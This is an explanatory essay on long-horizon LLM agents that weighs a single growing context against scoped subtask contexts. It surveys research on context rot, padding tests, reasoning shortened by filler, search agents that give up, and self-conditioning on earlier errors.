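# Monolithic versus scoped context in long-horizon LLM agents

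## How an agent's context grows, and what it means to scope it

A large language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reasons about its task, calls a tool (such as a web search, a database query or a computer command), reads the result and continues until it has an answer. One pass of the loop is a step. The model retains nothing between steps, so at each step the program has to supply all the text the next decision depends on, which is called the context. Most agents use the simplest method, which is to append every thought, action and result to a single record, a monolithic history, that the model rereads in full at each step. The alternative is a scoped context, in which the task is divided into subtasks and each decision gets only the material its own subtask needs. The choice matters most on long-horizon tasks, which take dozens or hundreds of steps,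 because late in such a task most of the record is unrelated to the current work.

### The loop and its record

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent loop much of its current form. The model writes a thought, then an action, and the environment returns an observation. A thought affects only the context, where the model can read it in later steps. On two interactive benchmarks, a text-based household game and a simulated shopping site, a model with one or two worked examples in its prompt had success rates 34 and 10 percentage points higher, respectively, than agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning. Keeping everything in context worked well on these benchmarks, and the designer did not have to decide what was relevant.

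Write $a_i$ for what the model produces at step $i$, its thought together with its tool call, and $o_i$ for the observation that comes back. After $t$ steps the monolithic history is

$$C_t = (\text{task}, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_t, o_t),$$

and the model reads all of $C_t$ in order to produce $a_{t+1}$. Nothing ever leaves the sequence. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same growth in a commercial product, OpenAI's programming agent Codex. When the model requests a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one.

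Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; 1,000 tokens come to roughly 750 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation lists 1 million tokens for its current Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic also warns on its page that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows, even when it fits in the window, an effect known as context rot.

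An agent's context can grow quickly. In *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial, Isabella He (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each and asked it to compare the organisms that researchers use to study ageing. The context held 1,058 tokens in the first step, 166,043 after the first four documents were added, and 335,279 in the fifth and last step. The documents made up 96.3% of that final context and the agent's own reasoning 1.7%, although the agent had by then taken notes on everything it had read. Across the five calls, the model read about a million tokens in total, three times the length of the documents.

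Runs can be much longer than five steps. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next, a Chinese open-weight model for programming, averages 154 steps and 8 million tokens per problem on SWE-rebench, a set of software-repair tasks. That total is many times larger than any of the context windows above, so most of it is presumably the same text read repeatedly.

### One trip, one record

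Travel planning gives an example of such a record. In the benchmark TravelPlanner, an agent has to produce a multi-day itinerary that fits a traveller's budget and wishes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes the tools, which query a local database: a flight search over about 3.8 million entries, searches for accommodation and restaurants by city, and a tool that returns the distance, time and cost of travel between two cities. In an invented run, two people with a dog want to go from Chicago to Denver, on to Santa Fe and home again, for $2,500. The run might begin like this.

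| Step | Action | Observation | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search flights, Chicago to Denver | 40 flights | Outbound flight |
| 2 | Search hotels, Denver | 60 hotels with prices and house rules | Denver hotel |
| 3 | Search flights, Denver to Santa Fe | No results | Onward journey |
| 4 | Search flights, Denver to Santa Fe | No results | Onward journey |
| 5 | Look up the drive, Denver to Santa Fe | Distance, time and cost | Onward journey |
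| 6 | Search restaurants, Denver | 80 restaurants | Meals |
| 7 | Search hotels, Santa Fe | 30 hotels with prices and house rules | Santa Fe hotel |
| 8 | Search flights, Santa Fe to Chicago | 2 flights, both expensive | Return flight |

At step 9 the agent chooses the hotel in Denver. It needs the hotel list from step 2, the fact that there is a dog, and a rough idea of the remaining budget. But it also reads 40 flights, 80 restaurants, a similar list of hotels in another city, and two failed searches.

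The failed searches in the example are realistic, as *CompAct-Bench* (2026) counts failed attempts among the ordinary contents of an agent's working context, along with instructions, reasoning, tool output and partial progress. The pointless repetition at step 4 is realistic too. *TravelPlanner* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, attributed 37.3% of the errors made by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to invalid actions and 6.0% to repetitive loops. Agents kept repeating an action after the environment had reported it as invalid or returned nothing.

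Agents can fall into loops even when the record is still short, so a long record does not fully explain the repetition. Yao and colleagues found an agent repeating earlier thoughts and actions on encyclopedia questions for which they gave it only seven steps. A single history does, however, keep every failed attempt in front of the model for the rest of the task, including during unrelated decisions.

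### Giving each subtask its own context

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, call the single history "entangled" and propose to take it apart. They treat the task as a dependency graph: each node is a subtask, such as finding flights or finding attractions, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second needs the first one's result. While the model works on a node it reads the goal of that node, the results of the nodes on which it depends, and what has happened so far inside the node. For subtask $j$ the context is then

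$$C^{(j)}_t = (\text{goal}_j, \text{notes}_j, a^{(j)}_1, o^{(j)}_1, \ldots, a^{(j)}_t, o^{(j)}_t),$$

where $\text{notes}_j$ stands for the handoff notes, the text that passes from the earlier contexts into this one. A context of this kind is node-specific. Where a separate model instance (often the same model, started afresh) does the subtask and returns a short result, that instance is a sub-agent.

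Advocates of the design claim two benefits, the first being better focus. Li and colleagues argue that a history spanning many subtasks makes it harder for the model to keep its reasoning on the active one, whether the agent plans one action at a time or writes its whole plan in advance. *CoDA* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this problem. An agent deciding on its overall strategy has to ignore pages of raw documents, while an agent carrying out one subtask has to ignore the history of all the others.

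Scoping also keeps errors local. If a search for a flight from Denver to Santa Fe finds nothing, the agent has to replan only the onward journey. With a single shared history, according to Li and colleagues, a local failure often leads the agent to replan unrelated parts of the task, and it may reconsider a good choice of hotel in Denver.

The same separation also has drawbacks. Suppose the onward-journey subtask settles on a hire car and passes on the note "arrive in Santa Fe on the evening of 5 March". The hotel subtask then picks a place without parking, because the note doesn't mention the car. Handoff loss is the drop in performance that occurs when a handoff note leaves out something that later work needs. A monolithic agent could still have missed the car, but the information would have been in its context.

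The second drawback is repeated reading. If the meals subtask receives only the names of the two hotels and needs to know which part of town they are in, it has to search for the hotels again, so the agent reads the same results twice. Both drawbacks matter more when the subtasks depend heavily on one another. A trip is a fairly hard case because all the bookings share one budget.

### What separation saves

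The saving in text is simple to work out. Take a task of 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and ignore the short task statement. After step $t$ the model reads a record of $2{,}000t$ tokens. The longest context that it ever has to read, the peak context length, is 100,000 tokens. Over the whole task it reads

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 50) = 2{,}000 \times \frac{50 \times 51}{2} = 2{,}550{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

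Suppose the same 50 steps fall into five subtasks of ten steps, each with its own context. Each context peaks at 20,000 tokens. The model reads $2{,}000 \times (10 \times 11)/2 = 110{,}000$ tokens per subtask, or 550,000 in total.

The peak falls by a factor of five and the total by a factor of about 4.6. The total falls so far because reading grows with the square of the length of a record: a run of $n$ steps that add $s$ tokens each costs $s\,n(n+1)/2$ tokens of reading, and cutting it into $k$ equal pieces divides that by nearly $k$ when the pieces are long. Bolin acknowledges the quadratic growth in Codex, and *CTXAgent* (2026) names the text re-sent with every request as the dominant cost of a long agent session. (Caching makes the rereading cheaper, but the cached text still takes up room in the window.)

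Handoff notes reduce the saving only slightly. If every subtask leaves a 500-token note and each later subtask carries all the earlier notes, the total rises from 550,000 to about 600,000 tokens and the peak to 22,000. Even if each of the last four subtasks also spends two extra steps looking up things that an earlier one had already found, the agent reads about 800,000 tokens, less than a third of what it would read with a single record. The case against scoping in an example like this one therefore has to rest on the quality of the work, that is, on whether the agent reaches as good an answer through five subtasks as it would have with a single record.

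### Three ways to shorten what the model reads

Scoping is one of several remedies for a long record, and results for one of them do not carry over automatically to the others.

Compaction replaces part of an agent's history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. In a second run of the ageing task, Isabella He set compaction to start at 180,000 tokens. A 2,783-token summary replaced everything before it, and the next context was 5,635 tokens long. The tutorial then checks the summary for six facts. The summary included three facts central to the comparison but omitted three figures from the documents' appendix tables.

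Losing an appendix figure does little harm if the agent can open the document again, but the agent may have no way to recover a lost rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods with four leading models on three long benchmarks, and found that compaction tends to preserve what the agent could have re-read from disk while dropping some of the rules that it could not. None of the methods, including one that saved the full history to a file, consistently beat a plain summary by the model itself. Anthropic also warns in the documentation for its agent software that instructions from early in a session may be lost, and recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the software adds to every request. On the trip to Santa Fe, the travellers mention the dog only once, at the start, and the agent cannot recover that requirement by searching for hotels.

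Trimming is more mechanical. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that deletes the oldest tool results once the context passes a set length and leaves a placeholder for each, so that the model can still see that it made the call. This needs no summary and leaves the model's own reasoning intact. In Isabella He's version of the ageing task, it removed the first four documents, about 164,000 tokens, and the context peaked at 173,137 tokens instead of 335,279. The agent did not reopen any document and wrote its comparison from its notes and the remaining documents. Trimming suits results that are easy to fetch again. Liu and colleagues object that an agent trained by reinforcement learning with its full history may reason worse when parts of that history are removed, because it never saw such contexts in training.

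Isolating a subtask keeps its text out of the main record from the start, whereas compaction and trimming shorten a record that has already grown. A sub-agent in Anthropic's software returns only its final response, so the main context grows by the length of that response, no matter how much the sub-agent has read.

Compaction and isolation also cut the context at different points. An agent usually compacts when the token count crosses a threshold or after a fixed interval. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* argues that a summary on a fixed schedule often falls in the middle of an active subgoal and erases what the model still needs. An isolated context ends when its subtask ends. Both methods share a weakness, since a model has to write a short text without knowing for certain what later steps will need.

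When does an agent do worse on a task with a single growing record than with separate contexts for its subtasks, and by how much? When those subtasks depend on one another, does the agent lose more from what the handoff notes leave out than it gains from the shorter contexts?

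## Padding tests: the same problem with more text around it

To test whether a long record harms a model, researchers can take a problem the model can solve, surround it with irrelevant text and see whether accuracy falls. The problem stays the same, so any loss comes from the extra text. Most of these padding tests involve no agent, but they isolate one of the two claims for scoped contexts, that a model works better when it reads only what it needs.

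### Why length alone might hurt

Nearly all current language models take in their context through a mechanism called attention. For each token that it processes, an attention head gives every token in the context a relevance score, turns the scores into weights, and averages the information in the tokens according to those weights. A token with score $s_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

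The weights always sum to one, so every token added to the context takes a little weight from the others.

In a toy model with a single attention head, one relevant token scores 10 and each of $n$ distractors scores 0. The relevant token's attention weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+n)$, where $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. With 1,000 distractors, this weight is 0.96. With 100,000, it is 0.18, so more than four-fifths of the total weight goes to irrelevant text.

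A distractor that resembles the relevant token takes far more weight from it. One that scores 9 takes as much weight as 8,100 distractors that score 0, so adding it to the original 1,000 lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.96 to 0.71.

Real models can do much better than the toy model. Because the weight depends on the exponential of the score, a modest rise in the score makes up for a lot of extra text. With 100,000 distractors, raising the score from 10 to 14.6 brings the weight back to 0.96. A real model also has many heads in many layers, so some heads can specialise in giving one kind of token a much higher score than the rest, and later layers can use the output of earlier ones. A model that reasons in writing can also copy the relevant facts close to where it needs them. The toy model therefore gives a reason to expect some loss from length, but no estimate of how much.

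### Finding one passage among many

Early padding tests mostly measured whether a model could find something. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when the passage came at the beginning or end and lower in between. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy fell below 56.1% when the right one was in the worst positions. Each passage had at most 100 tokens, so the passages totaled no more than about 3,000 tokens.

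The dip in the middle has not held up as a general rule. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models tend to favour the most recent text, and that in long inputs they often retrieve a fact from the middle more reliably than one from the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested eleven positions on its basic retrieval task and found no notable effect of position, though it did find an effect of length.

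Chroma makes search databases for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in short contexts, but its researchers were careful to hold the difficulty constant. They tested eighteen models on variants of the "needle in a haystack" task, in which a model must answer a question from one sentence hidden in a long document. When the question and the sentence shared little wording, the better models still did well on short inputs, but accuracy fell faster as the document grew than when the wording was similar. Adding one sentence that almost answered the question lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further, with a larger effect in longer documents. This fits the toy, in which a near-match does far more harm than ordinary filler, although Chroma offers no mechanism and some of its results are hard to explain by dilution. All eighteen models did better when the sentences of the surrounding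 document were in random order than when the document made sense.

Another of Chroma's tests comes close to comparing a monolithic history with a scoped context. It used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with a chat assistant. Models read either the whole chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the parts relevant to the question, about 300 tokens. Every model did better on the short version. Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer from the full history. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates of two events, when it did. However, the people who prepared the short versions knew the question, and the writer of a handoff note does not, so Chroma's result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit of scoping than to an estimate of it.

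### Accuracy can fall even when the model finds the passage

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether added text makes a model worse at solving problems even when it can still find the information it needs. They put filler between each problem's evidence and its question. The tasks were adding up three variables from a list of fifty, solving school mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and writing short programs. In a separate prompt, they had the model recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With filler bringing the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower.

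They then made the filler less distracting. Replacing essays with blank space reduced the harm but did not remove it. Next they blocked attention to the filler entirely, so that the model attended to exactly the same tokens as in the short problem. In the toy example, this would restore the full weight of the relevant token. But with 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 50 points, from 97%, on the sums of variables and by 19.6 points, from 86.1%, on school mathematics. Dilution cannot explain this loss, since the blocked tokens had no weight.

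The distance between the question and the evidence did change. Du and colleagues connect their result to earlier work that points to a bias in training, where models see some distances between related pieces of text much more often than others. But distance does not fully explain the drop. When they put the blank space before the whole problem, so the evidence was right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B, another small open model.

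There are two reasons not to read too much into these figures. A model that can recite a passage on request does not necessarily look it up when it has only been told to solve the problem, so "perfect retrieval" covers the ability and not what the model did while solving. And the large drops come from the small models. With blank space as filler, OpenAI's GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, and Google's Gemini 2.0 did 6 to 9 points better on school mathematics with padding than without. (The results for Claude are less reliable, because the rows for two different tasks are identical to the last digit.)

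Du and colleagues also tested a remedy that amounts to a small scoped context. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a fresh prompt containing only the recited text and the question. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. For GPT-4o on an established set of long-document questions, the gain was at most 4 points. The remedy works only as well as the recitation, so it is also subject to handoff loss.

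### Padding shortens the model's reasoning

Results from small models on school mathematics may not apply to current models, which write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested five such models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They presented each problem alone, together with a second, independent problem, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, or as the second turn of a conversation that began with an unrelated problem. For the problem alone, the table gives each model's accuracy, with its average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. For the other conditions, it gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the percentage change in reasoning tokens in brackets.

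| Model | Alone | Two problems together | After Shakespeare | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | −12.1 (−30%) | −6.7 (−43%) | −7.5 (−40%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | −19.9 (−39%) | −5.7 (−32%) | −1.7 (−19%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | −9.8 (−28%) | −9.8 (−51%) | −4.5 (−18%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% (23,090) | −15.8 (−41%) | −2.5 (−14%) | −0.3 (−6%) |
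| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | −9.8 (−34%) | −4.0 (−21%) | −2.0 (+3%) |

Shakespeare padding lowered the models' accuracy by 2.5 to 9.8 points. The models also reasoned less in every condition than when they had the problem alone, except for Kimi K2 Thinking in the second turn of a conversation. After the Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many reasoning tokens.

Putting two problems in one prompt lowered every model's accuracy at least as much as adding 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare did, although a second problem adds very little text. Part of the drop could come from the model's reasoning about one problem staying in context while it works on the other. But accuracy also fell on the problem that came first, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview solving 68.3% of first problems, compared with 82.8% of problems given alone. This drop is perhaps the most relevant number in the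 study for agents, since a monolithic agent often has several open subtasks in its context at once.

Padding mostly cut the reasoning that came after the model had reached an answer. On an easier set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B first stated a candidate answer after an average of 797 tokens when given the problem alone, and after 698 when filler came first. The reasoning after that point, where the model would normally check its answer, shrank by 36.1%.

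To see whether the filler itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost complete, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model continue from the same point with different amounts of filler in front. Without filler, the model finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of filler, it finished in 46%, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a check, became much rarer. Given the same partial reasoning, the model also chose the top confidence rating more often, in 90.4% of cases with 16,000 tokens of filler compared with 62.0% without.

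Less checking does not always mean worse answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% less reasoning in the second turn of a conversation, and its accuracy went from 89.6% to 88.7%. In a closer analysis of 30 of the olympiad problems, accuracy dropped mainly on those of medium and high difficulty. This suggests that padding matters little for the routine steps of an agent's task and more for the few that need careful thought.

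A prompt demanding the greatest possible thoroughness did not help much. It made gpt-oss-120b reason about 14% longer both with and without Shakespeare, so the gap in reasoning length stayed at 51%. Removing the filler worked better. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Gemma 4 had written with Shakespeare in its context, added an instruction to check everything again, and let the model continue. It reached 68.3% accuracy with the plays still in its context and 71.8% without them, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone.

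### A web agent with other tasks in its history

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, ran a padding test on agents that operate real websites. They took 56 tasks that agents running on Claude had already completed and split each into two dependent parts. In one example, the agent first looks for hotels near an airport and then for restaurants near "that airport", which the second instruction does not name. Between the two parts they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens.

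Success rates fell much further than in the tests above. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of the tasks with nothing inserted and 2.7% at 150,000 tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it acts, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. Averaged over the different lengths, both models got stuck in a loop until they ran out of steps in more than 40% of their runs. Often the agent carried on with the last task inserted. For example, it looked for restaurants on Yelp when it should have been finding the map of a theme park. In another run, it still looked for cruises on the specified site but had lost the port and the destination, and it stopped after a general search.

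However, Chung and colleagues changed more than the length. After inserting the other tasks, they also moved the browser to the last page of the last one. The agent therefore had to work out which website it should be on, a step the unpadded agents presumably did not need because they were still on the right site. GPT-4.1 failed to get back to the correct site in 72.0% of its runs across all lengths. A vague instruction and a browser open at the wrong page could also confuse an agent with a fairly short history. Isolating the effect of length would require moving the browser in the unpadded condition as well.

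Chung and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model summarise its history with respect to the current subtask before each step. At 150,000 tokens, this modestly improved the success rate of three of the four models, but the agent sometimes followed the last inserted task even when its own summary was correct. The full history remained in context next to the summary, so this did not test scoped context. In a scoped design, the agent would have received a note with the website and route of the cruise, and none of the other tasks.

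### The newest models

Most of these studies tested models that are now old, and newer models are far better at finding things in long texts. A common measure is the eight-needle version of OpenAI's MRCR benchmark, in which a long conversation contains eight similar requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% with about a million tokens of text, GPT-5.4 at 36.6% between 512,000 and a million, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5%. By September, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 73.8% and 91.5% in those ranges. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's long-standing problems.

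For retrieval from a long text, that seems right. Models do less well when they have to connect many pieces of a long input. GraphWalks tests this by presenting a network of nodes and links as text. According to Agentpedia, which summarises Anthropic's documentation, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it only had to list the nodes that link to a given node. When it had to trace links outward from a starting node over several steps, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. But Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input contains a bigger network, which makes the problem harder, so length alone cannot explain the fall.

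Long practical documents are still difficult for models. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a benchmark of reasoning over long and fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra has 41.7%. These scores do not measure the effect of length, because the benchmark has no short versions of the same cases.

The best models have largely overcome the failures to find a passage seen in *Lost in the Middle* and much of Chroma's report, at least up to half a million tokens. But Rodionov and colleagues still found a loss in reasoning in models from late 2025 and 2026. None of the scores for GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5 or Fable 5.2 comes from a test that pads a fixed, hard problem, so the size of their loss is a guess. A reasonable one is a few points on difficult problems. It could well be smaller, since Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the most accurate of the five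 models on the olympiad problems, also lost the least when the problems were padded with Shakespeare.

Anthropic claims more broadly that Claude Fable 5 does not lose track of a long task, even one that runs to millions of tokens, and that it uses notes it has written to produce better results. A task that long does not fit in the model's window, so this performance must depend partly on whatever carries the work from one context to the next. The claim is therefore weak evidence for a monolithic history.

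### What filler leaves out

Padding tests measure the benefit of a shorter context, but they cannot measure handoff loss. The padding, such as Shakespeare, is irrelevant to the task by design, so a model loses nothing it needs when someone deletes it. An agent's own history contains both relevant and irrelevant material. On the trip to Santa Fe, the list of Denver restaurants has no bearing on the choice of a hotel, but the hire car does.

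Padding tests may also understate the harm of a long record. Models quickly recognise Shakespeare as irrelevant, and Qwen3-32B mentioned the plays only in passing in the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues inspected. An agent's history is full of text that looks relevant but isn't, such as a list of hotels in the wrong city or a price from a search the agent has since repeated with other dates. This text is much closer to the near-matches that hurt models' performance in Chroma's tests. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas, two models did about as badly as before, but those lemmas were not near-matches for the problem being solved.

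Padding may also overstate the harm. Few models have trained on mathematics problems placed after the text of a play, whereas agents increasingly train on long records of their own actions, so part of the loss may come from unfamiliarity. A few hundred tokens of filler shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, which is hard to attribute to length. Rodionov and colleagues also retrained a small open model, Olmo 3, on examples that included irrelevant text. Its reasoning then stayed almost as long with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare as without, although its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%.

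Finally, the experimenter chooses the length and content of the padding, whereas an agent creates its own history. If a crowded context makes the model check less and accept a wrong result at step 20, the model reads that result at step 21 and may run searches because of it that lengthen the record. A test with a single answer at the end can't show this feedback. It can appear only in agents working from records they produced themselves, such as search agents on long research questions.

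## Search agents that give up before the window is full

A search agent fills its context with web pages, failed queries and abandoned theories, so it can show how an agent's own history affects its later steps. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. Each agent kept a monolithic history and had at most 100 steps to search, open pages and submit an answer. The context windows held about 200,000 tokens, or 256,000 for Qwen3.5.

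Xia and colleagues took their questions from three benchmarks. They used 100 questions from OpenAI's BrowseComp, which have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch the agent searches the live web, while in BrowseComp-Plus it searches a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They ran most experiments five times.

### Four ways for a run to end

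A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, classified each run based on its final answer and the reasoning just before it. An agent could give up, give an answer while noting that some clues did not fit, or give an answer it judged to meet every condition. A run could also end without an answer because it reached the step limit or filled the window. The classifications matched those of human annotators on 98.7% of 300 runs.

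One question required the agent to name the 2005 governor of a state that shares its state bird with another state, has the lowest population density in its country and borders another state for over 800 kilometres. The state was Arunachal Pradesh, in India, but the agent settled on Alaska. In its final reasoning, it acknowledged that Alaska borders no other US state and does not share its state bird, suggested that the question might contain errors, and named Alaska's governor anyway.

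The table shows how the runs on BrowseComp ended.

| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |

No run on BrowseComp reached the step limit or filled the window, so the agent ended every run itself. Xia and colleagues call the outcomes in the last two columns inconclusive search failures, and together these account for 45% to 58% of the runs. Failed short runs mostly ended in a confident wrong answer. As the record grew, accuracy fell sharply and inconclusive failures became the main kind of failure.

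This pattern is weaker on easier tasks. On xbench-DeepSearch, only 14% to 22% of runs ended inconclusively, and confident wrong answers were more common. The pattern may also be weaker in better models, since the rate of inconclusive runs on BrowseComp was 13 points lower for GLM-5.0 than for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues excluded closed models such as GPT-5.4 because their providers usually encrypt the reasoning, so the study has no data on the strongest agents.

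### Long runs are often failing runs

A long run may end badly because the record is long, because it is full of failures, or because the question was hard. To separate length from failure, Xia and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b label each step as struggling or not, based on whether the agent's reasoning mentioned repeated failures or a lack of progress. A run's struggle score is the percentage of its steps labeled as struggling. Runs with higher struggle scores generally ended inconclusively more often than runs of similar length with lower scores, and longer runs generally did so more often than shorter runs with similar scores.

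This doesn't show that failed attempts cause an agent to give up. A step counts as struggling if, for example, the model writes that it still cannot find the answer, and a run full of such statements is likely to end with another one. A hard question would also cause both the struggling and the giving up.

Question difficulty only partly explains why the agents gave up, because they sometimes did so on questions they could answer. Xia and colleagues grouped the questions by how often a model got them right in five runs. Even on questions the model usually got right, many failures were inconclusive, particularly on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus.

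Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They ran Qwen3.5 eight times on each BrowseComp question and kept the answer from the run with the shortest record. Accuracy was 56.7%, compared with an average of 35.0% for a single run. All eight runs used the same model and question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain why the shortest run did so much better. My best guess is luck, since a run that happens to find the right page early also stops early.

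Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, found much the same on BrowseComp-Plus. The benchmark's human labels of relevant documents let them see when each of six open-weight agents found useful evidence. Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, but their last new piece of evidence arrived, on average, at most 6.7 searches later than in correct runs. In 48% to 64% of wrong runs, the agent never retrieved a document that was sufficient to answer the question. When agents disagreed on a question, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that long searches are at least as much a result of failure as a cause of it.

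The sharp fall in accuracy with length is therefore a poor estimate of how much length itself reduces accuracy. Estimating that effect requires changing the record while keeping the task the same.

### An agent's own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, changed the record directly. They began with a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$, and one error ruins the task, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. It then has an even chance of finishing a task of length

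$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ this gives 69 steps, and with $p = 0.98$ only 34. A small drop in accuracy per step can halve the length of task a model can handle, so it matters whether $p$ stays constant as the record grows.

To test this, they gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model received a word and had to reply with the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, so an early mistake did not make the later turns wrong.

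Accuracy still fell over time. Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The larger the share, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which after many wrong answers may be another wrong answer. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

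Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those totals, so they presumably added all the numbers again. A search agent can rarely do that, because checking its earlier conclusions would mean repeating the searches. All four models in Xia's study gave up even though they reason before they act.

Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the model to check its previous total had mixed results, because the extra text filled the window sooner and the checks themselves contained errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, and showing fewer turns worked better than showing more. This works because the next turn needs only the latest total, so that total serves as a complete handoff note.

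Because running totals are very different from real agent work, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household game). These figures are rough because they depend on a subjective reading of each run.

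Wang, An and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, a small model, in *The Cost of Failure* (2026). The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs without a failed action, and in 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the record. Most of this gap probably comes from harder tasks. To isolate the effect of the record, they paused runs partway, inserted invalid actions with their error messages, and let the agent continue from the same state with the same number of actions left. Three inserted failures lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, compared with 5.6 to 5.9 for three neutral turns of the same length.

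About two-thirds of the harm came from adding turns of any kind, and the failures accounted for a further 1.9 to 3.8 points across all the settings they tried. Messages in this game are short, so the harm from the neutral turns can hardly be context rot in the usual sense. It may be closer to what Rodionov and colleagues saw when a few hundred tokens of filler shortened a model's reasoning.

In the same experiment, deleting the latest failed turn raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, although the two ranges come from different sets of runs.

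But a record of failures can be useful. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of their later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the first. Errors of the same type could be easier to recover from, so this is only weak evidence that the agents learned from the first error.

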